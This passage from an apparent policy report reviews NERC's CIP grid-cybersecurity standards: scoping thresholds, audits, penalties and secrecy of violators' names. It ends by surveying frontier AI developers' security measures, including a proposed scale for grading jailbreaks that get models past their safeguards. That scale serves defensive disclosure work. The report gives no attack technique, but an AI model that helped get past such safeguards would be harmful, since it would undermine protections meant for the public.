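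The proposed standards used the phrase "per system capability" in many places, which would have let companies exempt themselves where a system couldn't meet a requirement. FERC addressed concerns about this phrase in the order. It had raised a similar objection in 2008, and again in 2023, when a draft on cold weather let power station owners declare themselves exempt from protecting equipment against freezing. In the cold weather case, it told NERC to write objective criteria and name someone to review the exemptions. Drafts that need the industry's votes seem to attract such exceptions. Companies find it hard to give up exceptions that benefit them, so an outside reviewer is much better placed to catch them.

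FERC was also slow, taking about 20 months to approve the revised standards. NERC submitted its request in July 2024 and added to it in May 2025, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). After approval, companies have roughly two more years before the revised standards apply.

The same day, FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens protection for less critical systems. It will replace CIP-003-10, which FERC approved that same day as part of the virtualization package. NERC's board had a wider version of the monitoring standard, CIP-015-2, and a new physical security standard, CIP-014-4, on its agenda for adoption in June.

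### Too prescriptive or too slow

The industry's complaint that FERC is too prescriptive is strongest for the early years. A single order with more than 330 directives would have strained any drafting process that relied on borrowed experts, and must have contributed to the delays that FERC complained about. FERC's withdrawal of 41 directives in 2013 suggests that not all of its instructions were worth the effort. FERC still issues many directives at once. Its 2023 order on inverter-based resources contained more than 60 about what the new standards should say, by First and Faugust's reading.

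The best evidence for FERC's complaint about delay is the history of NERC's cold weather standards. NERC began work on a standard after a freeze disrupted the grid in 2011. After one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a low priority in 2013, it dropped the project and relied on voluntary guidelines and training. According to a 2019 report, a third of the power station owners and operators surveyed still had no provisions for winter. In February 2021 a storm in Texas led to the largest deliberate power cuts in US history, and hundreds of people died. NERC submitted its first cold weather standards that June, having started the project after another cold spell in 2018.

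A binding standard might not have prevented the disaster, but the voluntary approach had already had ten years to work. First and Faugust call NERC's decision to stop the project one of its most regrettable missteps. As FERC lawyers, they may be inclined to see NERC as slow. FERC shares some of the blame, because it could have ordered a cold weather standard at any time during those years, and they mention no such order before the storm.

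## Which parts of the grid the CIP standards cover

The CIP standards protect only the computer systems they define as covered. The first version largely let companies decide which systems those were, and more than two thirds of the companies that answered a NERC survey identified nothing as critical. NERC later replaced the companies' judgement with fixed thresholds. Most systems still fall below those thresholds and have to meet fewer requirements, and federal law excludes local distribution from the standards entirely.

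### When companies chose their own critical assets

Under the first version of CIP-002, the scoping standard, each company used its own method to list its *critical assets*, facilities such as power stations and substations whose loss would affect the reliability of the grid. It then listed its *critical cyber assets*, the computers and networks associated with those facilities. A company that listed no critical cyber assets had few further obligations under the CIP standards.

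NERC asked companies about their lists of critical assets and critical cyber assets for the second half of 2008. In *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, a letter to the industry dated 7 April, NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante (2009), reported that only 31 percent of respondents had named a critical asset and only 23 percent had named a critical cyber asset.

The overall figure didn't surprise Assante, because most of the smaller companies on NERC's register own nothing that would deserve the highest priority. The survey also counted companies rather than assets, so the lists may have covered a much larger share of the country's generating capacity. But only 29 percent of the companies that own or run power stations, and fewer than 63 percent of transmission owners, had named a critical asset. Dale Peterson, a specialist in control-system security, wrote the same day in *Assante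 Throws Down the Gauntlet on CIP-002* (2009) that he didn't think anyone could justify numbers that low.

Assante suspected that some companies had started by assuming nothing was critical and then added assets to the list. He suggested they start with every asset on the list and remove one only after showing that it didn't belong.

He also thought that the industry's usual planning method was misleading it. Engineers design the grid to withstand the loss of its most important single component, so a company that considers its facilities one at a time may conclude in good faith that the grid could manage without any one of them. But an attacker can reach many facilities at once from a distance, because they use the same networked technology. The attacker can also misuse equipment instead of just disabling it, for example by operating every protective device in a substation at the same moment.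 FERC had similarly warned in 2007 that cyber threats become particularly serious if several companies are attacked at once.

Assante asked companies to review their methods and lists before audits of the standard began that July. NERC also promised to examine whether 73 percent of the companies in two large groups could really own nothing that mattered to the grid's reliability. In a letter answering questions about the survey results, FERC (2009) called them "of significant concern".

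### Fixed thresholds and three categories

Gerry Cauley made confirming critical assets a priority for his first year as NERC's chief executive. NERC put CIP-002-4, a new version of the scoping standard, ahead of its other cybersecurity revisions, and Electricity Forum's *New cybersecurity standard a step closer* reported that the new version had passed an initial vote. It replaced each company's own method for identifying critical assets with fixed criteria, and a facility that met any one of them was critical even if its owner disagreed.

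Version 5 of the CIP standards, which FERC approved in 2013, kept fixed criteria but replaced the split between critical and non-critical facilities with high, medium and low impact categories. Companies now have to categorise their systems by the harm that losing or misusing them could do to the grid. The high category is for the most important control centres. Low-impact systems have fewer requirements to meet but are no longer exempt.

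For power stations, the main threshold is 1,500 megawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. A control system falls into the medium category if it affects at least that much generating capacity at one site. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019), a review of the grid's cybersecurity for Congress, traced the threshold partly to NERC's rule on *contingency reserve*, the spare capacity that operators keep ready to cover the worst single failure. NERC's staff considered the loss of one large facility in one event and assumed that neighbouring regions could supply some of the missing power. FERC's staff could not give GAO any other analysis to support the threshold.

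NERC had therefore taken the decision away from individual companies but kept the assumption that Assante had criticised. A reserve rule is a sensible guide to how much generation the grid can lose in an accident, but it is much less useful for judging what an attacker might do, because an attacker can target more than one plant.

The regional bodies that plan and coordinate the grid can put a plant that falls below the threshold in the medium category if they think its loss would be dangerous. It is hard to tell how often they do this, because FERC doesn't keep track outside individual audits.

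NERC has changed the criteria for control centres that run transmission lines. In March 2026 FERC approved CIP-002-8, which assigns points to each line a centre monitors and controls, with more points for higher voltages. A centre that reaches 6,000 points is generally medium impact, with an exclusion for local systems that mainly serve their own customers. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) describes a field test of 22 companies, some above the threshold and some below it. NERC found no effect on the grid serious enough to justify the medium category for any of them. The threshold therefore looks cautious, at least for the situations NERC modelled.

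The same order settled a disagreement about what counts as a control centre. A transmission owner has one if its computers can remotely control equipment at two or more locations, whether or not it has the authority to use them that way.

Some specialists want the standards to rely less on size. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that experts at a reliability event called for standards that reflect the risk and likely impact of an attack. Manny Cancel, a senior vice president at NERC, said that assets in the same size category are not all "created the same". He is right, but CIP-002 originally relied on risk assessments, which produced the 2009 survey results. Returning to them would make sense only if someone other than the owner made or at least checked the assessments. NERC and industry trade groups opposed a request for FERC to change how companies classify assets, according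 to a summary on RTO Insider's *Standards/Programs* page.

### How dividing a plant lowers its category

The threshold applies to what each control system can affect, not simply to the size of the plant, so the owner of a large plant can avoid the medium category without generating less electricity.

Take a plant with four 500-megawatt generating units, or 2,000 megawatts in all. The category depends on how the owner arranges the controls.

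| Arrangement | Capacity each system can affect | Category |
|---|---|---|
| One system controls all four units | 2,000 MW | Medium |
| One system controls three units, another controls one | 1,500 MW and 500 MW | Medium and low |
| Two systems control two units each | 1,000 MW each | Low |
| Four systems control one unit each | 500 MW each | Low |

If the owner installs two separate control systems but keeps a shared computer that can shut down all four units, that computer is still a medium-impact system.

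NERC encourages owners to divide their systems in this way. Its officials told GAO that the threshold is meant to protect systems whose shared weaknesses could cause the grid to lose 1,500 megawatts or more. If an owner divides its systems, an intruder who takes over one has to break into others to cause the same loss. NERC also said that the divided systems were very diverse, which makes a single point of failure less likely.

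GAO pointed out that attacking several systems may not be much harder than attacking one if they share a vulnerability. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of breaking into each of four independent systems, the chance of breaking into all four is about 6 percent. If all four run the same software and the attack depends on a single flaw in it, the chance could remain close to 50 percent.

NERC is right that separation improves security, and rewarding it is a good idea, but the reward here is an exemption from many of the other requirements. An owner that buys two copies of the same control system may have better separation but weaker protection for each copy, so overall security could improve or worsen. NERC could avoid this trade-off by requiring stronger basic protection for every system, including the divided ones.

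### Attacks on many small sites

Plants that were always below the threshold pose the same problem. An attacker might target four 1,400-megawatt plants in different parts of the country. All their control systems could be low impact, although together the plants can produce 5,600 megawatts, nearly four times the threshold. GAO noted that such an attack could also be harder to respond to than a local one, because the people and equipment needed might be in the wrong places.

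FERC told GAO that it had considered this kind of attack when it approved the threshold but had not evaluated it, because it lacked the information to construct a credible scenario. It hoped to get better data from a reporting standard it had approved in June 2019. That standard requires companies to report successful intrusions and attempts to break through the electronic boundaries around their protected systems. Because those boundaries surround the more important systems, the reports may contain little information about attacks on low-impact ones.

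There was little other evidence to use. GAO found that the Department of Energy had estimated the effects of cyberattacks with a model that covered only part of the grid, and represented that part as it had been in about 1980. GAO therefore found that nobody had checked whether the 1,500-megawatt threshold made sense for a coordinated attack, not that the threshold was wrong. It recommended that FERC check, and FERC agreed. NERC said that it saw no need to change the threshold yet, but that it shared the concern about low-impact systems and would keep the matter under review.

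### What low-impact sites must do

Most of the systems that the CIP standards cover are low impact. These systems come under CIP-003, which requires physical security, controls on electronic access and a plan for identifying and responding to security incidents.

NERC has added to the CIP standards since GAO's review. In March 2023 FERC approved CIP-003-9, which extended controls on suppliers' remote access to low-impact systems. Similar controls already applied to more important systems, as Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) explains. A supplier with access to equipment at many small sites is an obvious route for a coordinated attack.

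CIP-003-11 goes further. NERC based it on an October 2022 paper about the risk of attacks on many low-impact systems at once. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) lists the main additions for sites with outside network connections:

- Companies must verify the identity of remote users.
- They must protect login information while it travels over a network.
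- They must look for malicious communications in all traffic to and from their low-impact systems, where previously they had to check only suppliers' connections.

All 1,673 American companies that are subject to the CIP standards have to comply. FERC estimates that the paperwork will cost each company $14,938 over three years, and it expects the 406 small companies to pay about $19,000 more each to implement the measures. That estimate seems low for companies with many remote sites, but even several times as much would be a modest price for blocking an easy way for attackers to get into the grid.

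Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, thought the standard was too weak. Haddad objected that it requires companies to detect intruders but doesn't require enough of a response, and asked FERC to send it back. Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding, and a requirement to divide networks so that an intruder couldn't move from a minor system to a major one. FERC refused to make its approval depend on such changes. It replied that companies already need response plans for low-impact systems, and that NERC had reasonably chosen to start with access and detection.

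Haddad's objection has some merit, since Target's alarm system worked in 2013 but its staff failed to act on the warnings. But sending the standard back would have delayed the new controls, probably by years, and FERC can still order response rules separately. FERC also considered ordering NERC to study newer threats to low-impact systems. It decided not to after NERC argued that a study would duplicate its existing work, including a plan published in January 2026 for the future of the CIP standards.

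GAO has since closed its recommendation on coordinated attacks as implemented. About six and a half years after GAO's report, FERC approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens protection for systems below the threshold instead of lowering the threshold. This is arguably the better solution, since any threshold leaves some systems just below it, but low-impact plants are still subject to fewer requirements than medium-impact ones.

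### Local distribution

The CIP standards don't cover the wires and equipment that deliver electricity to homes and businesses, because Section 215 excludes local distribution. NERC can't include them by changing its thresholds, and FERC can't order NERC to include them.

GAO was concerned about internet-connected household devices that use a lot of power, such as heaters and air conditioners. They are connected to the distribution system, outside that legal boundary, but someone who took control of enough of them could in principle switch them on or off together, and the sudden change in demand could disturb the wider grid. GAO found that the federal plans it reviewed neither assessed this vulnerability nor set goals for dealing with it. Most of these devices belong to people outside the electricity industry, so even a law that extended the CIP standards to distribution companies would solve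 only part of the problem.

States can set their own rules for distribution. NARUC, the national association of state utility regulators, helped produce basic cybersecurity measures for utilities, which are binding only if a state chooses to enforce them. They include keeping an inventory of critical computer systems and ranking each system by its importance to delivering energy. AFCEA, a communications and electronics association, reported that the measures are matched to the CIP standards and federal guidance, which makes them easier to adopt for companies that already follow either.

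Another gap is in the communications between protected facilities, which lie beyond the boundaries the CIP standards protect. *Securing Grid Communications Infrastructure*, a technical brief, warns of a significant weakness there.

### Gaps against the federal framework

The CIP standards don't require everything the federal government recommends, even for the systems they cover most fully. GAO compared the requirements for medium- and high-impact systems with the Cybersecurity Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework has five functions, divided into 23 categories and then 108 subcategories. GAO counted a category as at least substantially covered if the CIP standards addressed two thirds or more of its subcategories.

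| Function | Categories fully or substantially covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Protect systems | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Detect incidents | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Respond | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Recover | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 3 |

The standards covered access control and incident response planning well. Some of the gaps were in areas that matter less for supplying electricity. For example, the recovery category they did not cover includes managing public relations and repairing the company's reputation. Other gaps were more serious. GAO found that the standards did not address containing an incident or monitoring for unauthorised devices and software.

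FERC officials said they had not assessed how to apply the framework to the CIP standards. They noted that it wasn't written for the electricity industry, and that some of it concerned suppliers that FERC has no authority over. GAO answered that the framework calls for companies to manage the risks from their suppliers, which doesn't require FERC to regulate the suppliers themselves.

NERC disputed the finding, but GAO stood by its analysis. NERC's own experts had found much more overlap, and NERC stressed that auditors must be able to check compliance with a mandatory standard, unlike voluntary guidance, at utilities across the country. This is a fair defence of some omissions, since an auditor would struggle to judge whether a company had properly decided how much risk to accept, as the framework recommends. It is less clear why the same difficulty would rule out monitoring for unauthorised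 devices.

FERC asked for public comments on the framework in June 2020 and later ordered CIP-015, the standard on monitoring inside networks. GAO then closed this recommendation too. GAO had asked FERC only to consider the gaps and decide whether to order changes, so closing the recommendation doesn't mean the standards now match the framework. In March 2026, GAO's third recommendation, for a full national plan on the grid's cybersecurity, was still open, and the Department of Energy had no date for completing the plan.

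### Whose expertise set the boundaries

*Regulatory capture*, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage, may be too narrow an explanation for the history of these boundaries. Rebecca Slayton and Aaron Clark-Ginsberg use the CIP standards to argue this in *Beyond regulatory capture*. They think people create expertise partly through political argument, and that this expertise reflects their values and working lives, whereas studies of capture usually treat expertise as neutral knowledge that exists before the argument starts.

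Their view helps to explain the 2009 survey. Power engineers had long experience of component failures, while security specialists were used to thinking about intelligent opponents. Working out which substations a hacker could use to bring down the grid required both kinds of knowledge. A company that applied its engineers' usual test could in good faith report that it had no critical assets. Reporting none also saved it money, and it's impossible to tell from the survey results which reason mattered more.

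Working on the standards seems to have brought computing staff and the people who run physical equipment closer together, although security rules and practical operation still conflict at times. *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the earlier research that found this and reports new interviews with 22 people who had implemented, audited or drafted CIP standards. The interviews suggest that the drafting process can still produce requirements that are out of date or suit only some of the companies involved.

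Clark-Ginsberg presented the results of a related project with Slayton in 2019. *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* (2019), the research institute CIRI's summary of the talk, reports that the CIP standards had reduced many cybersecurity risks but not all of them, and may sometimes have made risks worse. The box-ticking that Sahin and colleagues describe as a persistent criticism of the standards could be one cause, because a security team that spends hours documenting compliance for the systems on its list has less time to look for weaknesses in other systems.

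## How CIP audits and penalties work, and what they have achieved

A power company has no say in who audits it against the CIP standards, whereas a merchant chooses and pays the assessor that certifies it under PCI DSS. CIP auditors work for *regional entities*, to which NERC has delegated most monitoring and enforcement. Companies and auditors have reported thousands of violations since the standards became binding, and in 2019 one company agreed to pay a $10 million penalty. It is much less clear whether the grid has become harder to attack.

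### Who does the checking

FERC oversees NERC, and NERC oversees the regional entities, which deal with the companies directly. WECC, the regional entity for the western grid, had 492 American organisations on its register in May 2026, according to its *Oversight Trends Update* (2026). Regional entities audit registered organisations, make spot checks and collect *self-reports*, in which a company discloses its own violation.

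Utility executives help govern some of the regional entities. ReliabilityFirst's *Impact Report 2025* lists new directors from FirstEnergy, Exelon and American Electric Power's transmission business, although ReliabilityFirst enforces standards against companies like theirs. FERC requires the compliance staff to be free of undue industry influence and expects NERC to audit the regional entities. In 2021, FERC found that NERC had failed to complete those audits, as First and Faugust note. Even so, a regional entity doesn't lose a client by being strict, which is an advantage over the PCI system.

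### One violation from start to finish

The municipal utility of Homestead, Florida, went through the whole procedure for a one-day fault. On 24 September 2018 it violated a standard on balancing electricity supply and demand, and on 4 October it reported itself to its regional entity. It finished *mitigation* (correcting the fault and taking steps to prevent a repeat) on 21 February 2019, and the regional entity verified this on 13 March. In a settlement, the city agreed to a $22,000 penalty without admitting or denying the violation. NERC (2019) sent the case to FERC on 27 June, nine months after the fault.

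That filing is called a *notice of penalty*. It sets out the facts, the standard and the proposed penalty, which takes effect after 30 days unless the company asks FERC to review it or FERC decides to do so itself. FERC normally lets the penalty stand. In January 2019, 29 days after NERC had filed one batch of cases, FERC issued a short notice that it would not review them further (FERC, 2019).

Few companies contested enforcement. Of 1,025 violations that NERC published in spreadsheet form between 2011 and 2020, only 44 had no settlement agreement. First and Faugust found just one case in which FERC independently re-examined all the evidence, and it upheld the $52,000 penalty.

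CIP cases follow the same steps. An audit can uncover violations before it starts, because companies check their own compliance first. In a notice filed in April 2019, NERC (2019) described an unnamed company that found ten violations while preparing for a CIP audit and reported them all.

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act requires a penalty to "bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and to take account of the company's efforts to fix the violation promptly. The original ceiling was $1 million per violation per day. It is now $1,584,648, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*, so a single violation lasting 30 days could in theory cost about $47.5 million. That ceiling dates from January 2025. Federal agencies normally raise such ceilings every year, but a government shutdown prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 inflation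 figure, and OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a White House budget office memo, told agencies to keep the old amounts.

### When every violation needed a file

In the first years, regional entities audited every company against the same applicable standards, whatever its size, and documented every violation at length. Even a trivial violation with no penalty produced a settlement agreement, a second document restating the agreement's terms, the original report, a mitigation plan and certificates that the company had carried it out. In 2008 FERC asked for more detail, including exactly how many days each violation had lasted. It also began to review settlements as closely as contested cases.

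Companies and auditors reported more than 1,200 violations that year, and the regional entities couldn't keep up. In October 2009, NERC tried to clear part of the backlog with a single filing that covered 140 organisations (NERC, 2009). Of the 564 proposed penalties, 541 were for zero dollars and the other 23 totalled $91,000. NERC and its regional entities had been spending much of their effort on cases they didn't think deserved a fine.

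FERC accepted the filing and told NERC to match the paperwork to the importance of the violation, suggesting something like a parking ticket for minor ones. NERC's first such process lasted only from January to August 2011, because its criteria excluded too many cases. The second, *Find, Fix, Track and Report*, remained in use. A company corrects a minor violation, and the record is a brief spreadsheet entry. In 2015 FERC accepted an even lighter category, the *compliance exception*, for minimal-risk violations that don't warrant a penalty or a formal enforcement action. Some companies with good internal controls may now keep a log of such violations instead of reporting each one separately.

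This is *risk-based enforcement*, and it applies to audits too. Regional entities assess how much damage each company could do to the grid, then use that assessment to decide what to examine and, in many cases, how often.

NERC wanted to relax reporting and oversight more than FERC would allow. It argued that publishing trivial violations one by one wasted resources and distracted the public from serious ones. FERC insisted on publication in 2015 and again in 2017. In 2022 it refused to replace its monthly review of minor cases with periodic samples, or to drop the minimum frequency of audits for the organisations that run the grid from hour to hour. The regional entity decides which violations count as minor, and FERC can check that decision only if it sees them, though NERC was probably right that few people read the spreadsheets.

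### The $10 million penalty

On 25 January 2019 NERC filed notice of a $10 million penalty against a group of companies it did not name, for 127 violations of the CIP standards. The previous record for security violations, set the year before, was $2.7 million, according to Steptoe's *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*. E&E News and *The Wall Street Journal* soon identified the group as Duke Energy, one of the largest power companies in the United States.

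The violations took place between 2015 and 2018, and most were self-reported. CIO Dive, a trade publication, listed the causes as a lack of managerial oversight, poor processes, inadequate training and weak internal controls. SecurityWeek reported that NERC classed 13 of the violations as serious and the vast majority of the rest as moderate or medium. But NERC judged that together they posed a serious risk to the grid. SecureWorld quoted NERC's complaint of "repeated failures to implement physical and cyber security protections", many of them over long periods. It was not clear whether any intruder had exploited them.

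The penalty averaged about $79,000 per violation. Under the original ceiling, NERC could have sought $127 million by counting only one day per violation, and many violations lasted far longer. Duke's 2018 revenue was about $24.5 billion, so the penalty equaled less than four hours of revenue.

One reason for such a discount is that the company reported most of the violations itself, and a regulator that punished self-reports severely would soon receive fewer of them. Another is that the settlement also required the company to finish correcting the faults and take steps to comply in future, which may well have cost more than the penalty. But a company that compared the likely fine with the cost of a thorough security programme would have found little reason to spend the money.

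Duke had paid an even smaller penalty, $5,000, in 2010 for violating some of the same CIP requirements, according to *Duke Redux* by Michael Mabee, a campaigner on grid security. This shows how small penalties could be at the time. It doesn't prove that Duke ignored the first warning, because a large company can break one requirement twice in quite different ways.

### Withholding violators' names

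Even a fine that is small for a big company can hurt it if customers and investors hear about it. FERC's rules ordinarily require a notice of penalty to name the violator, except where publication could endanger the system's security. NERC routinely applied this exception to CIP cases. On the day it named Homestead as the recipient of a $22,000 penalty, NERC (2019) withheld the name of a company in the north-east that had admitted a CIP violation and paid nothing.

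NERC's *Submitter's Rights Letter, FOIA-2019-19* (2019) defended the practice three days after the $10 million filing, in response to a Freedom of Information Act request for several older notices. NERC argued that the full notices were exempt from disclosure because they contained sensitive information about critical infrastructure. The concern is reasonable, because a notice that describes a weakness is of limited use to an attacker unless it also names the organization that has it.

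Critics answered that secrecy protects the company as well as the grid. In *Motion to Intervene*, Mabee (2019) asked FERC to review the $10 million penalty and to publish the name, the full notice and the settlement. Without them, the public could not judge whether the penalty was adequate or whether the same company kept reappearing. Mabee (2019) reports in *Duke Energy Notice of Penalty Docket Shut Down!* that FERC closed the case that August without releasing the name.

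FERC had taken a middle course in some of the older cases. FERC's *Notice of Intent to Release* (2019) disclosed one violator's name because the violations were administrative, the company had corrected them, an audit had since taken place and a lot of time had passed. This test is sensible because once a company has closed a gap and an auditor has confirmed it, the name is much less useful to an attacker but still useful to everyone else.

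The staffs of FERC and NERC abandoned this approach in September 2020. Since then, NERC has asked FERC to keep each entire CIP penalty filing confidential, so the public doesn't get even a redacted version. The newspapers' identification of Duke may have encouraged the change, because it showed that redacting a name does not always hide it. As a result, nobody outside the system can now follow a CIP case from violation to penalty, as anyone can with Homestead's.

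### What the counts of violations mean

NERC still publishes totals. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026), citing NERC's latest annual enforcement report, reported that the backlog of violations had fallen by nearly 50 percent in a year. Five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 new cases in 2025, compared with 89 for the most frequently reported operating standard.

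Individual penalties under the operating standards also remain public, and they vary widely. RTO Insider's *Notice of Penalty (NOP)* lists a $1.25 million settlement with Entergy, whose staff had allegedly ignored several high-priority warnings, one of which led to some customers losing power. In another settlement it lists, the Texas company Luminant paid nothing.

Many CIP requirements involve repeating a task, such as checking a software update or removing a former employee's access, on a large number of machines, which gives companies many chances to make a mistake. The high number of CIP cases therefore doesn't necessarily mean that companies are worse at security than at running power lines. In the western region, CIP self-reports rose by about 50 percent in four years. WECC points out that new versions of the standards and the strength of companies' internal controls, among other things,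 affect how often companies report, so a company that improves its checks may report more violations while becoming safer.

### Looking for results

FERC staff lead a few CIP audits themselves each year and publish the general lessons without naming the companies. In 2025 they found some evidence of good practice: most of the security procedures at the audited companies met the requirements, though some risks remained, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*.

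Auditors reached much the same conclusion in 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* describes several new solar, wind or battery plants that were already selling power before anyone had assessed their computer systems under the CIP standards. One operator had run above the size threshold for more than a year before it registered with NERC. Auditors also found artificial intelligence tools in use inside protected networks. Companies generally controlled what the tools could reach, but not all in the same way. These reports cover only a small number of companies each year, which are not a random sample, and they measure whether companies follow the standards, not whether attacks fail.

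Companies report few actual attacks. They must report cyber incidents that meet the criteria in CIP-008-6, one of the CIP standards. *Four Years In*, an analysis of the data, counts 2 reports in 2021, 8 in 2022, and 3 each in 2023 and 2024. RTO Insider's *NERC: Cyber Event Reports Continued Decline in 2025* (2026) counts one in 2025.

Seventeen incidents in five years across a continent's utilities could mean that the defences work, that companies fail to notice intruders, or that the criteria leave out most of what happens. It is hard to rule out that companies are missing intruders, because none of them has to monitor for intruders inside the protected boundary until 2028. The fall from 3 reports to 1 is too small to be much of a trend.

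It is easier to judge how well power companies have prepared for winter than how well they have defended against attackers, because cold weather tests thousands of power stations at once and everyone can see which ones stop. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reported that FERC and NERC credited better preparation and transfers of power between regions with helping to avoid deliberate blackouts. They cannot say how much of this the binding cold weather standards achieved, because no two storms are alike and some companies would have prepared anyway, but they can count the failures. By contrast, a well-defended control centre has the same record as one that no capable attacker has yet tried to enter.

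FERC has been asking NERC for better measures for over a decade. In 2014 it said that the lighter treatment of minor violations had made enforcement more efficient, but that it was "difficult to gauge the direct benefit" to reliability. The next year it asked for evidence such as faster detection and correction of faults, and in December 2024 it asked for a full set of measures. NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) responded with measures of its work on standards and enforcement. These may show whether NERC does its job quickly and consistently, but they will not show whether a utility that complies is harder to break into.

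### Paperwork or security

The most persistent complaint about the CIP standards is that they reward records over protection. An auditor can't see whether an engineer reviewed a firewall months earlier, so the company has to keep proof. A company can pass because its engineer signed the form without looking, while one whose engineer did a careful review but lost the form has a violation to report.

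NERC's planning committee accepted part of this. In 2011 it drafted 18 recommendations meant to let companies focus more on reliability and less on the administrative side of compliance. Fear of violations also affects the drafting of new rules. In 2024 NERC told FERC that worry about compliance could stall a standard, and proposed a grace period for some new standards, when companies could discuss their difficulties without risking a penalty.

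FERC replied that auditing compliance requires some documentation, and that keeping records can also help a company focus on the task itself. Without records, a regulator has to take the company's word, and the critical asset lists that companies drew up in 2008 give little reason to do that.

Paperwork and security can be hard to separate, as a case in White & Case's notes on CIP enforcement shows. A company in Texas went about three years without properly completing a process that the standards had required since July 2016. To correct this, it drafted a procedure, set up a compliance committee, trained its staff and promised that a senior manager would approve its list of identified systems by November 2019. It had no relevant earlier violations and paid no penalty. The missing document was the one used to identify which systems the company had to protect, and every other control depends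 on it.

A legal minimum probably helped most at companies like that one, which had not done the basics and had no competitor or customer pressing them to. Companies with capable security teams may have benefited least, and those teams now spend some of their time producing evidence for audits. Researchers could test this by comparing how often intruders get into similar power stations just above and just below the threshold for stricter rules, but there are too few incident reports, and the penalty files that might help have been confidential since 2020.

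## What security rules frontier AI developers have today

PCI DSS merged five card networks' security programmes, and NERC based its first measurable standards on old operating policies. A group of frontier developers could also start from existing text: an industry body's recommendations, the companies' own safety policies, a draft standard for defending against hostile states, and a European code that lists specific measures. Very little of this material requires a developer to reach a particular level of security.

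### The industry bodies

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to a consortium of frontier AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its *Membership* page lists only those six. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, so even a strict rule that every member followed would not cover several companies with models worth stealing.

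An applicant to the Forum must show that it can build or deploy frontier models. It must publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing risks and have a review process that could delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. The membership criteria set no minimum standard for protecting model weights and don't mention audits, fines or expulsion. The Forum therefore seems to have about as much power over its members as NERC had over utilities in 1968.

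The Forum's main text on protecting models is *Foundational Security Practices*, from July 2024. In it, the Forum makes some specific recommendations, including encrypting stored weights with a strong method such as AES-256, giving each person and program only the access it needs, and requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on critical operations. But the Forum offers all its recommendations as a starting point that may not suit every firm, and it says independent audits can help a firm even when nobody requires them.

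The Forum said that later papers would go into more depth. Its *Publications* list up to July 2026 has no second paper devoted to protecting weights, though it includes papers on incident reporting and on adversarial distillation (training a rival model on another model's outputs). The most recent security paper on the list, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), is a preliminary overview of how an attacker might exploit an AI system that can use tools, store memories and delegate work to other systems.

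In March 2025 the Forum's members also formally agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and threats, including attempts to gain unauthorised access to models (*FMF Information Sharing*). This could help a company learn of an attack on a competitor before the same attacker targets it, but each company decides how to respond to such a warning.

The Coalition for Secure AI started in July 2024 as a project of OASIS, a body that publishes open technical standards. Its founders included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with security firms and companies that mainly use AI, such as PayPal. Its working groups write voluntary guidance on subjects such as the software supply chain, AI agents and the digital signing of model files. Signing lets a recipient detect whether someone has altered a model but doesn't stop anyone from copying it.

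In June 2026 the Forum told a congressional subcommittee, in *The AI Security Landscape*, that better cybersecurity practices and standards were one way to manage the risks from the latest models. Some members want more than guidance. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait*, published that December, describes a race "being run without rules" and calls for safety regulation.

### A shared scale for jailbreaks

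In November 2026 the Forum proposed a scale for rating *jailbreaks*, unusual prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the scale rates jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how broad their scope is and how easy they are to use. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft scale, which it worked on with partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme.

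Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act at all. The new shared scale could settle the common dispute over seriousness, but it doesn't address the other two complaints.

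Under PCI DSS, an approved scanning vendor generally has to fail a shop that has a flaw rated 4.0 or higher on CVSS, although the score was originally just a description of the flaw. A consortium could likewise attach requirements to jailbreak scores, for example by giving members a week to fix any jailbreak above a certain score. That still wouldn't protect weights, because a jailbreak is a way to misuse a model that remains on the developer's machines.

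### What the developers promise

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published its own *frontier AI framework*, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A framework is a policy that identifies which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the company would then take. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve such policies, including some from companies outside the Forum. The table summarises what five of the versions listed there promised about theft. Companies have since revised some of these policies, and Anthropic has moved to version 3.0.

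| Framework | Promise about theft of weights |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Above a capability threshold, protection against most attackers, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders |
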